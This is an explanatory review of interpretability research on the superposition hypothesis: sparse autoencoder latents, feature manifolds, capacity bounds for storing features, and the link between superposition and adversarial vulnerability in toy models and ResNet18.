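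Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. Mixing gives latents components in common, which makes their directions overlap more. In the toy experiments, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in both models the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Latents were also most useful at around that value in a benchmark of over 100 tasks, each of which uses a few latents to detect a property of a text. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

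Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the right one. For layer 5 of Gemma, it barely changes over a wide range of values. They add that a mixed latent is not necessarily a mistake, because the model itself may merge correlated features, as the 2022 toy models did.

A higher L0 may also cause other problems. In synthetic tests by Bhalla and colleagues, increasing the number of active latents turned capture into dilution, so one setting may not suit both correlated features and manifolds.

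### Latents that are rarely silent

Although training favours sparsity, SAEs regularly contain latents active on 10% to 50% of tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the densest latents in GPT-2 often include pairs pointing in opposite directions. It conjectures that such pairs are an optimisation failure in which one latent cancels spurious activity in the other.

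In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents (defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens) come from the SAE's training process or from the model's activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, though they should have reappeared if training alone produced them. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

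A simpler explanation for the opposite pairs is that a latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Most of the latents active on more than 30% of tokens belonged to such a pair.

Sun and colleagues found plausible roles for many dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant at every token. Others, near the output, promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of these is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A pair of latents tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing the pair made the model's predictions less spread out. Some other latents in the same part of activation space had little effect when removed, and their role remains unclear.

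Dense latents such as those for position and letters fit the linear representation hypothesis well, since each pair describes one quantity along one line. They contradict only the claim that all features are sparse. The 2022 toy model can accommodate them, because it represents important dense features in their own dimensions while sparse features share the rest. The removal experiment does not show whether Gemma divides its dimensions this way.

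Some dense latents in the middle layers are harder to interpret because their meaning seems to change with the text. In one passage, a pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used another language model to classify which side each continuation matched. For the pairs that steered best, this judge's verdict was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples it was given came from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. The latents may encode an abstract property that is hard to name, or they may mark whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed label will describe them.

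### Different latents in the same subspace

If latents correspond to a model's own features, SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its cosine similarity to any latent in that SAE was at least 0.7.

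On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The stable share was much lower for the GPT-2 with random weights. Stability can therefore distinguish a trained model from a random one where automated descriptions may not. However, a stable latent could still be one piece of a manifold.

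Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Descriptions of the unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Unstable latents from different runs still lay in much the same subspace, so they were not random.

A synthetic test shows how this could happen. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did recover structure in the plane as a whole. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a reason. Reordering or rescaling an SAE's latents changes nothing, and some changes to the directions within a group of latents that are active together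 may also make little difference.

This account fits multidimensional features, but the unstable latents in GPT-2 occupied a subspace much larger than a weekday plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59% to 65%). That subspace could contain many small manifolds or something else, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises as in their synthetic test. A comparison by Bhalla and colleagues bears more directly on manifolds. According to Shi and colleagues, it showed that runs agreed weakly on latent directions overall but more strongly within individual manifolds.

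Instability also depends on the SAE's design and training. At a similar L0, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Raising the number of active latents in a TopK SAE from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. The higher L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend may therefore make latents less reproducible. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

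### Learning subspaces directly

Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE (SASA), which learns subspaces from the start. It arranges its latents in groups and keeps only the groups with the strongest overall response to each input. The latents within an active group can take any values, positive or negative, with no penalty on each one. A different penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

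The GPT-2 experiment used 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active per token. The baselines were three ordinary types of SAE with the same total number of latents and the same target of 120 active latents. One main measure was absorption, in which a feature's main latents fail to activate because a more specific latent has taken over. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because another latent represents that word.

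| Measure on GPT-2 | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption in families such as weekdays and colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretation score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

For the fourth measure, the researchers tried to identify, for example, which weekday a text mentioned, using either a single SASA group or up to six ordinary latents. SASA's gain on this measure is large, but it also loses much more prediction quality, 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.3. Its interpretation score is lower too, possibly because one short description rarely covers everything that activates a group.

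A SASA group does not necessarily represent a single feature. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's six dimensions. Cutting the group size from six to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%. The number of dimensions in a group also doesn't reliably show how many a feature needs. In a synthetic test, groups matched to one-dimensional features had an effective dimension of 7.1, and the penalty on unused dimensions reduced it only to 4.2.

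## Whether the superposition hypothesis is refined or displaced

The term "superposition hypothesis" is used for two claims. The narrow claim is that a layer can hold more recoverable features than it has dimensions. The wide claim is that a list of sparse features, each with its own direction, is the right description of a network. Either could be true without the other. A layer might hold 10,000 recoverable features in 1,000 dimensions, while its most important computations might use curves that no list of directions describes well. A small network might have one neuron for every feature, which would fit the wide claim without any superposition.

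Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, named and criticised a version of the wide claim in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith defines a feature as a direction with a specific function in the model, and the strong hypothesis is that every mechanism breaks down usefully into such features. He accepts that networks represent some things along directions, but in a later review of his post he wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong outright. One of his reasons is that it leads to a regress, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain what gives the feature its meaning. Smith's answer is the feature's function in the rest of the network. This is a good argument against treating a labelled list of features as a full explanation, but it has no bearing on how many features fit into a layer.

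Most of the disputed findings concern the wide claim. Circular and curved representations are evidence against treating features as a list of separate directions, however many features there are. Incidental polysemanticity removes one argument for the narrow claim but is not evidence against it.

### Refinement

Engels and colleagues drop only the premise that each feature lies along a single line. They still treat activations as sparse sums of nearly orthogonal contributions. Chris Olah, in his note for Anthropic, also requires that scaling a feature change only its intensity, and suggests that multidimensional features might make interpretability research easier.

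There is also evidence against the premises that refinement keeps. In fixed-width text, the character count is always active, so it is not sparse. In Llama 3.2 1B, the representations of the mean and spread of a number distribution do not add. The onion networks encode a token's position in the length of a vector. Defenders can answer each case. They can exempt a few dense features, treat the mean and spread as one feature, and point out that the onions appeared only in small recurrent networks.

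It is also unclear how low the dimension of a "low-dimensional" feature has to be. Olah suspects that networks embed manifolds in more complicated ways than the manifolds' basic shape requires, to set the distances between points. If so, components that look like noise around a simple circle may be essential. The character count is one number, but the curve that represents it needs about six dimensions.

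### Incompleteness

Superposition explains why feature directions overlap, but not why particular features overlap with each other. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) illustrates this gap with a test. Someone who fully understands an activation space should be able to describe it in concepts they understand, and another person should be able to use that description to build a space that works equally well. An SAE user could describe every latent, record when each one is active, and specify that the latents be given random, nearly orthogonal directions. The resulting copy would have the right features active on the right inputs, but the features for months of the year, for example, would not be arranged in order. Mendel argues that a model could do less with this copy. Supplying the SAE's decoder matrix would restore the arrangement, but the description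 would then fail the test because it would include a huge table of numbers that nobody understands.

Adam Scherlis, who also led the earlier work on capacity, points out a conflict with the original theory. If feature vectors overlap only because there are too few dimensions, the size of each overlap should be unrelated to what the features mean. In practice, related features have similar directions, and when a larger SAE splits one latent into several, the new latents have related meanings and similar directions.

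Mendel allows that a defender of the hypothesis might add the correlations between features to the description. Scherlis replies that this concedes the point, because the full set of correlations nearly determines the vectors. Simple counting supports him. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the decoder matrix has 10 million entries, but there are about 50 million pairs of features, so the table of correlations would be longer than the matrix it was meant to explain. The table explains the matrix only if a simple rule generates the correlations, as Karkada and colleagues' translation symmetry does for calendar words.

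Prieto and colleagues also call the standard account "incomplete", but their criticism is milder because they still treat activations as a sum of feature directions and change only the theory of interference. Their results are therefore compatible with refining the superposition hypothesis.

Mendel suggested that such circles are typical. In reply, a co-author on the weekday-circle paper agreed that features are not all independent and nearly orthogonal, but had not found striking geometry everywhere. The team had looked through plots of 500 GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 Mistral 7B clusters, and in Mistral only the weekdays and months were clearly interesting, though the search may have missed other examples.

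A second reply is that the model may not use some of the arrangement of its features. GPT-2, for example, represents the months in a circle but cannot do calendar arithmetic. By Mendel's own test, a copy only has to work as well as the original, so structure that no later layer uses does not need explaining. The incompleteness argument is therefore strongest where interventions have shown that the arrangement matters, as with the character count.

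One comment on Mendel's post identifies the version of the hypothesis that has failed. In that version, the total interference on a feature matters, but not which other features cause it. This is true for the toy model's independent, equally important features, but false for correlated ones.

### Displacement

Mendel also considered it quite likely that a new theory would replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a by-product. Suppose, for example, that distances in some space measure how much sentences differ in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would then be close to sentences about other blue things and other boats. A clustering method would find a "blue" group and a "boat" group, although the space is organised by distance and has no list of groups.

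Bhalla and colleagues, at Goodfire and several universities, treat manifolds as the basic unit of representation. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds, and a direction is the special case of a manifold that is a straight ray. Superposition arises when the manifolds' subspaces together need more dimensions than the layer has. The model is close to the refined hypothesis and replaces only directions with manifolds. In practice, this changes what researchers look for. If manifolds are the basic unit, unstable latents and unreliable steering with single latents would be expected, because the latents divide a curve into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks satisfy their model exactly, and they describe the word "manifold" as "partly hope".

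Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, consider how data is structured at different scales. A small SAE may have one latent for scientists, while a larger one has separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. In their view, the size of the SAE sets a resolution, which researchers should match to the finest detail the network has learned. They borrow the idea from renormalisation, which physicists use to describe one system at several scales. Each scale would then have its own list of features. This is so far a research agenda, and they have not yet identified the natural scales of a real network.

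The most radical approach starts from the model's computation. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) distinguishes features of the activations, which summarise their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Analysing one layer's activations in isolation may reveal the first kind and miss the second.

The post's clearest example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x². The next layer uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum of neurons that comes closest to x². Nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from others, so an SAE or PCA will probably return different ones. The direction can be found from the outgoing weights, and a commenter pointed out that it can also be found from gradients, which measure how the output responds to each neuron.

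In another example, a model represents the colour and shape of an object, and later layers read the two separately. Training an SAE on red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles favours one latent for each combination, because then only one latent is active instead of two. This can reverse when several colours and shapes are active at once, since three of each would need nine combined latents or six separate ones. In both cases, training favours the sparser set of latents, whether or not the model uses it.

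Some commenters found the examples sound but the title too strong. One argued that the model does not think in words like "red", so a list that translates its activations into human concepts is valuable even if it divides them differently than the model does. Apollo Research answered that the individual neurons also describe the activations completely, and nobody considers that enough. It added that if researchers must consult later layers to find the right division, they have conceded the main point. Another commenter defended studying activations, arguing that one cannot tell from the weights alone what a classifier is distinguishing, or therefore whether it is safe. Apollo Research accepts that its argument is not conclusive, and doubts that existing multi-layer methods solve every example.

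The calendar experiments give the argument some support from a real model. The circle of months is the obvious structure in the activations, but Llama 3.1 8B adds months with the circles it uses for decimal numbers. The post rejects the inference from the structure of the activations to a list of the model's features, but it does not reject the narrow claim. Its most realistic example is a superposition of computations, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons.

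### Whether refinement rules anything out

If a feature may have any dimension, shape and correlation, the refined hypothesis risks fitting every possible network, because one could call the whole activation vector a single feature. The independence requirement that Engels and colleagues impose partly guards against this, but any two features that violate it can be merged into one, and the definition does not limit merging. Smith says it is "a common move" to rescue the hypothesis with a vaguer definition of "feature", and warns against adding "epicycles".

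Some observations would still count against refinement. Olah's version of the hypothesis rules something out, since the onion networks already violate it. Additivity is also testable, as Sarfati and colleagues showed with the mean and the spread. The hypothesis can survive one failure by merging the two quantities into a single feature. But if a third and fourth quantity also had to join that feature, it would soon fill much of the layer, and the hypothesis would be true but useless. For the test to be fair, researchers would have to set the maximum number of dimensions for a feature before looking at the data.

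Smith also suggests that, if the strong hypothesis is true, sufficiently wide SAEs should converge on one true set of features. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The later finding that about half of the SAE latents in GPT-2 reappear in nearly every run gives only partial support, because those SAEs all had the same design.

### How many features fit

The narrow claim is easier to make precise because there are mathematical limits on what a decoder can recover. Suppose a layer with d dimensions stores m features, at most k of them active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. A linear decoder has to estimate every strength to within ε. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng derived bounds for a decoder that must succeed on every combination of k features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compares these with bounds for a weaker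 requirement, that the decoder succeed with high probability on a combination chosen independently of the feature directions.

| Requirement | Decoder | Dimensions, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | Linear | k² log m are enough, and (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |
| A given combination, with high probability | Linear | k log m are enough |
| Every combination | Sparse optimisation | k log(m/k) are enough |

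Sparse optimisation is a nonlinear search for a small set of features that would produce the activation. The number of features appears only inside a logarithm in every row, so a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, provided few are active together.

Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. If 20 features are active at full strength, their overlaps with another feature have random signs and partly cancel, leaving interference of about √20/64, or 0.07. If all 20 overlaps happen to have the same sign, the interference is 20/64, or 0.31. Keeping the typical interference small therefore requires d to grow in proportion to k, the number of active features, while keeping the worst case small requires d to grow roughly as k².

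Vompa's guarantee includes the constants. Without noise, the decoder succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For d = 4,096, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives these limits:

| Features active at once | Features the layer can store with this guarantee |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 660 million |
| 30 | About 130,000 |
| 40 | About 1,800 |

At 40 active features, the guarantee covers fewer features than the layer has dimensions, so orthogonal directions would accommodate more. The formula is conservative, and Vompa's simulations show that a Gaussian approximation predicts failures more accurately, but capacity still depends heavily on k.

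SAE experiments on two small language models suggested that around 200 latents should be active per token. If 200 features were active at full strength in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 1.2% of the inactive features would have readouts above 0.5, which is about 12,000 false positives with a million features. To avoid these errors, a model with so many active features would need very unequal strengths, directions arranged to reduce interference, or a nonlinear decoder.

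The main assumption behind Vompa's result is that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. The incompleteness argument is based on evidence that the directions are related to which features occur together. Vompa notes that this kind of arrangement can help with familiar combinations, but that unusual ones such as "Christmas in July" require control over interference. He also argues that standard SAEs, which estimate all their latents in a single step, can find only features that a linear decoder could read. A transformer might decode a denser code over several steps, in which case SAEs would miss some of what it stores.

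Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues cite Adler and Shavit, who showed this for certain families of sparse logical tasks. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. The bounds in the tables therefore do not limit how much a network can compute.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that makes a network fail because of a change too small for people to notice. Superposition suggests a mechanism, since an attacker can look for combinations of small feature changes whose interference adds up. Suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Changing each by 0.005 produces a change of total length 0.1, but it moves the target's readout by 0.2, twice as much as a change of the same length to the target alone.

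Elhage and colleagues had already demonstrated adversarial attacks on toy models. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy models, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and varied sparsity so that the models ranged from no superposition to a lot of it. They then attacked each model by changing its inputs to increase the reconstruction error, limiting each change to 10% of the average input's length.

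Models with more superposition were more vulnerable. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the original form of attack, which targets one output at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. The exception was that vulnerability dipped under the stronger attack when features formed antipodal pairs. Sparsity also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparse models look less vulnerable.

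In the reverse experiment, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models examined closely, average interference was about twice as high without this training. Yet the models trained this way were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

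To study a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately at the same sparsity, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more latents. In the network's last stage, a clean image activated 126 latents on average, compared with 128 for an image altered by a one-step attack and 351 for an image altered by a stronger, repeated attack. In the earlier stages, the repeated attack raised the number by 12% to 39%.

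The toy experiments are convincing because they change superposition and robustness in turn and measure both. In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could change only robustness, and had to infer superposition from the SAE's error. The lower error could have other explanations, although they could think of none. SAEs with few active latents also reconstruct curved features poorly, so the error would fall if the features became flatter or if activations varied along fewer dimensions. Attacked images may activate extra latents partly because they differ from the SAE's training data. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that adversarial examples may have several causes and that they cannot estimate how much superposition contributes.

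Even so, this is the best evidence that the original hypothesis still makes useful predictions. It connects interference to a failure that researchers had documented long before the toy models. The prediction needs only the narrow claim, because multidimensional features would interfere in the same way wherever their subspaces overlapped.

### Measuring superposition in real models

Nobody can directly measure superposition in a trained language model, because that would require a list of the model's true features. SAE latents cannot serve as that list, because the researcher chooses how many latents the SAE has.

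The usual alternative is to argue from the facts that models have learned. Olah notes that an SAE with 13 million latents, trained on one of Anthropic's Claude models, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about individual coffee shops and street intersections. He reckoned there were at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, and inferred that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. But a fact stored in the weights need not have its own direction in the activations. A network could compute a café's location from its name and the surrounding text without having a feature for that café in any layer.

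Word identity at a model's input is a more direct case. GPT-2 gives each of about 50,000 tokens its own vector in 768 dimensions, so the vectors must overlap, and the model can evidently tell the tokens apart. This satisfies the narrow claim, but under the easiest condition, with only one feature active at a time. A harder test would choose more named properties than a middle layer has dimensions, with many active at once, and check whether a single decoder can recover them all.
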